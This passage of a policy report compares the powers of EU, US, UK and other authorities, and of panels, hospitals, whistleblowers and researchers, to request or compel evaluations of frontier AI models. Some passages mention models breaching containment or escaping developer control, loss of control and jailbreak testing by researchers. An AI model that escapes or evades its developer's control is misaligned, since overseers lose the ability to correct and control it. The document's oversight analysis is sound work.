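In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, Arab48 reported. No evaluation under Article 92 appears to have followed so far, though the article doesn't oblige the Commission to announce one. The Commission does seem to be preparing for one. It is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It has also appointed a scientific adviser whose work includes model testing, as it announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

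The office has limited staff for this. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those staff also read the replies from more than 30 companies, hold the dialogues and handle complaints. The Commission could appoint outside experts for an evaluation, but they would come from the same small field that the developers already draw on.

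### What the American government can only ask for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining advanced models before release. The order is about hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark, whether a model is capable enough at it to count as a "covered frontier model".

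Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. A developer that offered only three days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

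The government can't use the order to require any of this. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If a developer doesn't take part, the agencies can presumably test its model only once it is on sale, like any other customer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for attackers. Even when the order works as intended, the public may learn little, because the developers' confidentiality terms apply to the government's access.

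The same report mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. The government had therefore stopped a model at least once, even though it had no general right to examine one. From an evaluator's point of view this is the wrong way round, because an authority that can stop a model but cannot insist on testing it may have to rely on the developer's own evidence or on leaks.

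The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also works by agreement with the companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted in June that Congress had never formally authorised the centre. The draft bill would have authorised it, along with $100 million a year for three years.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can subpoena documents and testimony. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Subpoenas could obtain records of tests a company has already run, but they would not give a new evaluator access to the model.

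### Who would have duties under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill in July 2026 that would create a much stronger system. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set duties by developer size, and developers in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers below. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

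| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework. Hire an outside auditor every year |
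| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO |

The bill's computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill counts computing power used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, so a developer could not escape the threshold by splitting the work. But a company that built a highly capable model with less computing power would have no duties under the bill. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, and could raise them but not lower them. If training becomes more efficient, it may make sense to lower the computing threshold, which would take another act of Congress.

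### The annual audit and the IVO

The annual audit would check whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor wouldn't need a licence but would need proven competence, including experience working with people who know frontier-model safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have a right of access to the records, staff and systems it needed, though the developer could insist on reviews at its offices and restrict note-taking. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

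Such an audit could give a good mark to a company that faithfully followed a weak framework. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should reduce the problem. For the very large developers, the bill would also have an IVO assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate.

Under the bill's unusual definition of "adequate", the developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO would therefore have to judge the benefits as well as the risk. Judging the size of a risk, as METR did for Anthropic, is already difficult. It is unclear who has practice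 weighing a small chance of catastrophe against, say, faster drug research, or how two IVOs would reach the same answer.

The bill would give IVOs "timely access upon request" to whatever unredacted materials, staff and systems are reasonably necessary, which leaves the developer some room to argue about timing and scope. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this access as available "at any time", but the bill uses that phrase for the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment. Developers could impose only narrow security rules on an IVO, to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to report any material limit on its access.

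IVOs would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so a company could not bury a bad report or persuade the IVO to soften it before the government saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the findings, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether it considered the response adequate.

The developer would still choose its IVO, so the bond-rating problem would remain. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had spotted the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer had not carried out. An IVO that went easy on a client would risk its whole business. This is a better safeguard than anything in the voluntary arrangements, though it depends on somebody noticing the failure, and a rare catastrophic risk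 can go unnoticed for a long time.

The drafters seem to have worried about capacity. The duty to retain an IVO would start no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one "with capacity to accept an engagement". If no IVO qualified, the duty would never start, but a single IVO with room for one client would be enough to begin the one-year wait for every very large developer. The bill lets IVOs subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, and it would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether there are enough IVOs.

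### Referrals and emergency orders

If an IVO decided that a model's failings posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For less urgent failings, it could recommend changes and report them. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked for government tools that could make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke the bill's procedural duties, for instance by refusing access to an IVO, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the bill doesn't clearly penalise a developer that meets those duties and keeps a poor safeguard.

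The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, without waiting for an IVO. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger were too close. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

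A developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. It could ask a court to lift a provisional order only on constitutional grounds, and could challenge a final order only in the federal court in Washington, D.C. Anyone who violated an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

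The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration, which has already suspended Anthropic's model, would have to follow this procedure to suspend any model on that ground.

The bill's closest counterpart to the EU's Article 92 is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment by an IVO, though only of very large developers. The grounds are fairly broad. The Under Secretary could use the power to check an earlier finding, to see whether a developer had made the recommended corrections, or to monitor a significant change in risk, for example after a critical safety incident.

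Hardly anybody else could trigger an assessment. Members of the public could report a critical safety incident in confidence, but the Under Secretary "may" review their reports and must review those from developers. State attorneys general could receive reports if they chose, sue developers over violations, and ask the Under Secretary to reconsider excessive redactions, but they couldn't order an assessment. Researchers, business customers and hospitals would have no right to request one. The hospital's missing allergies would not count as a critical safety incident, because the bill reserves that term for events such as theft of model weights, loss of control and harm from a catastrophic risk.

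### Anthropic's draft, and where the bills stand

Anthropic has drafted a rival bill, which it circulated confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would need no licence, so the government would lose its main means of punishing careless ones. The government would also have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary block the model first and defend the decision afterwards.

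The difference between the two approaches to orders would matter most in an emergency. A court is a good protection against a government that wants to punish a company for political reasons, which a developer might reasonably fear. But a judge would need technical evidence, which the government might not have if no evaluator had been inside the company. Unlicensed evaluators would at least be easier to find in a small field. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though the company conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

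The FRONTIER Act is only slightly further along. The House referred it to two committees when its sponsors introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a House vote in December on a combined AI bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. According to Politico, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

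Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, so she will probably have to introduce it again.

### What the states add

State laws mostly make developers produce documents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. In 2026, California added laws on verification standards and a registry of evaluators. Common standards would make results easier to compare, and a registry would help a company or court find a qualified evaluator, but neither can by itself give an evaluator access to a developer's systems.

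New York also has a state testing programme, but its testers can use only public information, which puts them in much the same position as uninvited evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers over transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois. Because the clause covers obligations on developers, a registry that regulates only evaluators might survive. Trahan's rewritten version would also preserve stricter state laws, so states could give evaluators more access than Congress does.

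| Authority | What it can demand | What it must show | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 91 | Documents and information from a developer | That it needs them to check compliance | Yes, in late August 2026, with more than 30 companies |
| European Commission, Article 92 | Access to a model for evaluation, including source code and weights | That the information it has is insufficient, or that it is investigating a systemic risk | Apparently not yet |
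| European Commission, Article 93 | Corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall of a model | For measures against a systemic risk, a serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation | Apparently not yet |
| US agencies, Executive Order 14409 | Nothing. They can ask for up to 30 days' early access | Nothing, because developers choose whether to take part | There is no power to compel |
| Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony | That it is examining possible unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, with Anthropic and OpenAI |
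| Under Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act | An extra assessment of a very large developer | A need to check findings, corrections or a change in risk | No, the bill is not law |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act | Records, staff and systems of the developer that retains it | That the access is reasonably necessary for its assessment | No, the bill is not law |
| Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act | A halt to the development, release or internal use of a model | An imminent catastrophic risk | No, the bill is not law |
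| US government, Anthropic's draft | A court order blocking a model | An imminent catastrophic risk, to a court's satisfaction | No, it is only a draft |
| New York's testing programme | Nothing beyond public information | Nothing | There is no power to compel access |

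## Who else can set an assessment in motion?

Hospitals, researchers and national regulators have none of the Commission's powers over frontier models. To get a model assessed, they must persuade someone who has those powers or test the public version themselves. EU law gives several of them a formal way to ask, and the scientific panel has the strongest one.

### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. According to the European Commission, most are academics, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society.

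Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The second kind of alert can lead the Commission to put the model in that class, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, and the developer then has stricter duties. This could matter for a model that falls below the Act's computing threshold but is as capable as models above it.

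*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to back an alert, which means 31 people when all 60 seats are filled. The panel must also have rules for voting by silence procedure, in which members who raise no objection by a deadline normally count as agreeing, so an alert may pass without 31 people having studied the evidence.

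The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or ask for changes. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. It can first ask for more information, and the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so a decision could take much longer.

The panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a particular task, makes the request, and at least a third of the members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur must show that they couldn't do the task without the information and that they are asking for no more than it needs. The AI Office checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, usually two other members, may see the information supplied. The rapporteur must first promise to use it only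 for the stated purpose and explain how they will protect it.

If the AI Office refuses a request for information, it must tell the panel why. The regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons for closing an alert, even though an alert needs more votes and would usually concern something more serious.

The Commission chooses the rapporteur for each task in consultation with the panel's chair, so the panel would find it hard to use information requests to pursue something the Commission does not want to pursue. Members can start work on an alert at any time, but apparently without pay, since experts earn fees only for work the AI Office has requested.

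The panel doesn't appear to have issued any alerts yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, announced on 25 November 2026, mentions none. After a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, members contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The announcement calls these the AI Office's requests, so the members were probably advising the office rather than using their own right to request information.

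Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. The Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months into that year.

Members can't be employed by a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. In such a small field, it is hard to decide who counts as independent. For example, the member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which now has an agreement to work inside OpenAI. The rule mentions only the expert's own contracts, so readers have to judge a case like this from the declaration.

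Outsiders have no right to put a model on the panel's agenda, but they may be able to take part in a hearing. If at least three panel members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise one to gather evidence for an alert. The list of participants and the conclusions are public. An association of hospitals could present discharge letters from many places that omit patients' allergies. It would still have to convince a majority of the panel that these omissions are a risk at EU level.

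### National authorities

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems on the market obey the Act. An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and the model is one component of it. National authorities oversee many of these products, but only the Commission can enforce the duties that apply to general-purpose models.

A national authority that suspects a problem with the model itself can ask the Commission to use its powers, including the power to evaluate. The request must be necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own work. Article 88, which creates this right, contains no deadline and no duty to give reasons, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

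National authorities have a stronger right to an answer about products like ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the system. Amendments to the Act, in force since late July 2026, put the AI Office in sole charge of most such products. They also let a national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect a breach ask the office to look into one. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it won't. If it acts, it must keep the authority informed of major developments and the outcome, leaving out anything confidential.

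If an authority investigating a high-risk AI system, one used in a sensitive area such as hiring, can't get the information it needs about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office must then pass on whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

National authorities can also ask for the scientific panel's help. The AI Office again checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, but here it also considers the panel's capacity and whether every country can get access to the experts. It has two weeks to handle a complete request and must give reasons for a refusal. The authority's government may have to pay fees, which under the 2026 amendments are equivalent to what the Commission pays the experts for similar work. This is simpler than the old arrangement, but a small country may still hesitate to pay for help that its larger neighbours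 need less.

### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 covers public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. Their request is the only one in this section that obliges someone else to run a test.

Suppose an equality body suspects that a recruitment tool built on a frontier model ranks women lower than men. It can ask for the tool's documentation. If the documents don't show whether the tool broke the law, the body can make a reasoned request for a technical test. The market surveillance authority must then organise one within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The authority would test the recruitment tool, but since the tool sends applicants' CVs to the model, the test could reveal a good deal about how the model treats those CVs.

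The 2026 amendments changed how the body gets the documents, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*. Before, the body could ask for them directly. Now it asks the market surveillance authority, which must hand them over and, where necessary, get them from the company without undue delay. The bodies still keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly. The amended rules also no longer limit these document requests to certain high-risk systems.

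The right to a test still covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments postponed the rules that define them. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Until then, equality bodies probably can't make much use of the right.

### Complaints from businesses and the public

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a test or a reasoned answer.

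The AI Office has an online form for complaints about the products it supervises. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), complainants must identify themselves, and the office gives each complaint a reference number and may forward it to a national authority. The form excludes complaints about developers' duties for general-purpose models, because Article 85 is in the part of the Act that covers AI systems.

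A ChatGPT user can complain that the product breaks the rules for AI systems. Since the amendments, the AI Office can use its inspection powers in response, even before it opens a formal investigation. But the user can't use the form to complain that OpenAI failed to assess the systemic risks of the underlying model.

A patient whose allergy was missing from a discharge letter would complain to the national authority. If the authority had sufficient reason to think the hospital's letter-writing tool endangered health, it would have to evaluate whether the tool complied with the Act. The authority would then be investigating the hospital, and the investigation might never extend to the developer.

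Article 89 gives companies that build on someone else's general-purpose model the right to lodge a complaint about its developer with the AI Office. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions the developer allegedly broke and give reasons for the allegation. Complainants can attach evidence they gathered themselves, but they can't stay anonymous. The 2026 amendments appear not to have changed Articles 85 and 89.

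The hospital would probably qualify if it had built the tool itself, since the Act counts anyone who develops a system for their own use, under their own name, as its provider. If it had bought the tool from a software firm, only the firm could use Article 89, and it might not want to fall out with its own supplier.

The hospital would also need to allege a breach, most likely that the developer failed to disclose the updated model's limitations. If the developer had documented the fault, it might have complied with the Act, leaving the hospital with an unsafe tool and no grounds for complaint. Article 89 also gives the complainant no right to an answer or an evaluation.

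### Whistleblowers and state attorneys general

People who work for a developer may know exactly what an assessment should look for. The AI Office has a separate whistleblowing tool for employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer it supervises. Unlike the complaint routes, it allows anonymous reports. Whistleblowers can follow their report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without revealing who they are.

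A whistleblower can't order an assessment, but might tell the AI Office which documents to demand or that the company's answers were incomplete. Incomplete answers could give the office grounds to evaluate the model itself. Tip-offs are especially useful because the office has no stated power to interview staff during such an evaluation.

Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects them from retaliation by their employers. Most frontier developers are American, though, and it's less clear how much this would help an engineer in San Francisco. Anonymity may be the better protection there, though a detail known to only a few people could still reveal who wrote the report.

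In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, see reports and challenge redactions, but not order an assessment. But an attorney general who sued a developer could use the normal court process for obtaining evidence, and might persuade a judge to let an expert examine the model. That would be slow and would require a suspected violation.

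### Researchers who test without asking

Many independent researchers want to test public models without asking anyone. They can do this through the ordinary interface, and they mainly need the developer not to punish them for it.

*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that companies' terms of service often prohibited the methods that safety research depends on. For example, researchers weren't allowed to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to American national security, and in theory they risked a ban or a lawsuit if they did. Some companies also suspended researchers who reported flaws.

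In July 2023, many prominent companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and their co-authors later reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some developers paid researchers for finding security holes, but few protected research into a model's safety. That record is a reason to be cautious about the White House pledge of September 2026.

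The brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise by a company not to ban or sue researchers who test its models in good faith. Researchers who look for security bugs in ordinary software already have something like this. Many software companies offer safe harbours, the field has settled norms for disclosing flaws, and the Department of Justice has safeguards for good-faith research. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for similar protection for AI research.

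Deciding who is acting in good faith is difficult. A biologist checking whether a model will explain how to culture a pathogen types much the same questions as somebody who wants to culture one. A company could ask researchers to register first, but they would then need its permission again, and it could turn down its critics. It could instead let them register with a university or another independent body. Some dangerous subjects might still need to be limited to invited people.

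The seven-company review is more than two years old, and some developers may have loosened their terms since. The clearest changes by companies in that time are the autumn's agreements with embedded evaluators, but these don't help a doctoral student with an ordinary account, because a promise to METR doesn't cover anyone else.

A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers more access. They could show that the public version of a model leaves out allergies, but would need the developer's help to find out why. Still, a hospital can attach published findings to a complaint as evidence, and a panel member can use them to prepare an alert.

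### What each of them gets

The table sets the actors against the five things that a right to request can mean.

| Who | May ask? | Gets a reasoned reply? | Gets an assessment? | Gets access? | Sees results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel, by alert | Yes, by majority vote | A decision, but no duty to give reasons | Only if the AI Office agrees | Only members the Commission appoints as evaluators | Members who advise on any measures may see some |
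| Scientific panel, by information request | Yes, with a third of members | Yes, if refused | No | To documents, for the rapporteur and contributors | Only what the documents contain |
| National authority, about a developer's own AI system | Yes | Yes, within four months | Only if the AI Office agrees | No | The outcome, without confidential details |
| National authority, about a model | Yes | No stated right | Only if the Commission agrees | To relevant information, when investigating a high-risk system | No stated right |
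| Fundamental-rights body | Yes | No stated right | Yes, for a high-risk system if documents are insufficient | To documents, through the national authority | It is closely involved in the test |
| Company building on a model | Yes, if it alleges a breach | No stated right | No | No | No |
| Any person or organisation | Yes, about AI systems only | No stated right | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower | May report, anonymously | No stated right | No | Only through their job | No |
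| State attorney general, under the FRONTIER Act | Only for fewer redactions | No stated right | No | Perhaps through a lawsuit | Yes |
| Independent researcher | No special standing | No | Does it personally | Public version only | Has their own |

The AI Act gives nearly all the useful rights to public bodies. A hospital can request an assessment but isn't entitled to anything further, while a national authority is entitled to a reasoned answer to some of its questions.

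### Should more people be able to ask?

The main argument for wider standing is that the people affected by a fault often see it first. Neither a developer nor the scientific panel is likely to test whether a model drops allergies from one hospital's letters. In November the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. These are sensible priorities for 60 experts, but they leave many other problems for other people to notice. Klyman, Longpre and their co-authors make a similar case for safe harbours, which they think would make evaluations more numerous, diverse and independent.

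People who first notice a fault may not be able to explain it. A hospital, for example, may blame the model for a mistake in its own software. It is therefore reasonable to ask complainants for examples and dates. But Article 89 of the AI Act makes them identify which article the developer broke, even though the hospital needs an assessment because it doesn't know what went wrong. This requirement favours companies with lawyers over those with the best evidence.

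Wider standing would also make it harder for an authority to ignore a problem quietly. The AI Office can close an alert without giving reasons, and Article 89 does not require it to answer a complaint. If more people could request an assessment and get a reasoned reply, outsiders could at least see which problems the Office had chosen not to pursue.

Confidentiality is the usual objection to letting more people request assessments, and it is a serious concern when deciding who gets access to a model and who sees the results. Model weights are valuable to thieves, and a full report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But people can request an assessment without seeing the weights or the report. Even when the panel asks for information, the AI Office shows it to only a few of the 60 members. A regulator could accept requests from thousands of people and still show the confidential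 material to the same few evaluators.

Requests and replies can also leak sensitive information, though these risks are smaller. A request might contain a working jailbreak, so requests shouldn't automatically be public. If the AI Office refused a request because it was already investigating the same fault, giving that reason would reveal the investigation, so it would sometimes have to give vaguer reasons than the requester would like.

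Complaints from rivals are a harder problem. A company that builds on one developer's model may also sell its own models, and it could lodge a complaint just before its competitor's next launch. Even a weak complaint takes up the competitor's staff time, and a leaked one could frighten customers. Article 89 offers some protection, because complainants must name themselves and give reasons, and they have no right to see what the AI Office finds, but it sets no penalty for a baseless complaint. But a rival may be one of the few companies able to recognise a serious flaw, and its motive matters much less if the AI Office can check the evidence.

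Wide standing could also favour whoever complains most effectively. A large company or a well-run campaign can write a convincing request, while patients may not know that software wrote their discharge letters, and so wouldn't think to ask. An equality body or a patients' organisation might notice a pattern across cases, which is one reason to give organisations standing as well as the people directly affected.

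## What can countries without a binding law obtain?

A country with no equivalent of the EU's AI Act depends on what developers will agree to, and sometimes on what the developers' own government allows. British officials faced this problem in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the American government had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic seems to have complied, since it did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to ensure its own systems were secure before partners got the models.

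The two governments settled the matter within three weeks of the first news reports. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI could again test leading models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

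### What the British institute can ask for

AISI has announced agreements with several developers. In December 2025 it expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research memorandum. Its May 2026 agreement with Microsoft covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on how society can withstand AI's effects. AISI calls its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntary.

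No British law requires a developer to grant any particular request. The developer could refuse to hand over a model before release, a version without safeguards, or its own test results. It could also refuse to let evaluators retest a model after a fix, a chance AISI never properly got with GPT-5.5. A memorandum of understanding usually isn't legally enforceable, and in September the White House asked the companies to refuse such requests.

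However, a company that turns AISI away loses tests by one of the best-funded public teams in the field, and may have to explain why. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), AISI's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million that its American counterpart receives. Few other governments can offer developers such well-funded testing.

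The British government has not proposed a law to change this. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its plans for the parliamentary session, contained no dedicated AI bill (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). In October Narayan promised to consider stronger legal protections and better incident reporting. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told ITPro that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

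A backbench MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill in September, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system able to do serious damage to national security by overpowering or evading the authorities. The government could monitor and restrict the "precursors" of such a system, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This might give the government some information about frontier models, but it would not give AISI a right to test them. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, and without government backing it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

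The most serious proposal comes from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator that could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

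The committee would keep the regulator separate from AISI, which would supply technical evidence. This seems sensible, because developers may be more candid with scientists who can't fine them. But whenever a developer stopped being candid, AISI would depend on the regulator, so the two would have to work closely together.

### What a smaller country can do

Most countries have neither a leading developer nor an institute like AISI. If the health ministry of Sierra Leone wanted to put a chatbot built on a frontier model into rural clinics, it would need to know whether the chatbot's advice is safe, including when patients write in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language.

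A country without a binding law could look for a partner. In May 2026 AISI and Australia's AI Safety Institute agreed to work together on best practice in evaluation and to share research findings. This is useful to Australia, but AISI and its American counterpart promised each other more in April 2024, when they agreed to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The two institutes later tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. Two years after the 2024 agreement, the White House still asked for AISI to be left out.

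Sierra Leone has less to offer a partner than Australia does, but it may still benefit from an announcement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister. He said on 30 November that he was opening AISI's capabilities and expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents this as a way to help make frontier models safe. The announcement is the nearest thing yet to an invitation for other governments to ask for AISI's help. Much will depend on who pays, how AISI chooses among requests, and what terms developers set. A company that lends AISI a model for British purposes may not want it tested on behalf of another country.

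AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance on best practice, written for third-party evaluators. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full ability, keep logs and find bugs.

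The network's joint tests have a similar purpose. In a 2025 exercise, members tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information to improve their testing methods. A small institute can learn how to run an evaluation by taking part in a joint test, but the network does not appear to offer any country an assessment on request.

The ministry may get more from a paper by Singapore's institute on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. It covers realistic test environments, representative data, and how to combine automatic scoring with human judges. The ministry could hire a local university to test the chatbot this way, with nurses playing patients. This would require no more access than any customer has.

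A country without a binding law could also read what other governments publish, such as AISI's results on the hacking skills of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. These are free, but AISI chose the questions, so Sierra Leone's central bank would learn more from them than its health ministry. A country that relies on AISI also misses out on results whenever AISI loses access, as it did in September.

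Open-weight models are an exception to much of this, because anybody can download them and a government can examine one in depth without the developer's consent. They are also not far behind closed models. AISI found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The obstacle is computing power, because the largest models need expensive hardware to run. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that participants at the November summit on AI safety in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

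### What the declarations of autumn 2026 added

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint statement on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders signed at first, and leaders from 31 countries attended a follow-up meeting in late October, according to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*. The statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The signatories also want countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation".

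That last phrase would help Sierra Leone most, but it is the vaguest. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the statement isn't binding and creates no testing regime. Neither the United States nor China signed it at the launch. A signatory could quote the statement to a developer, but the developer would be free to ignore it.

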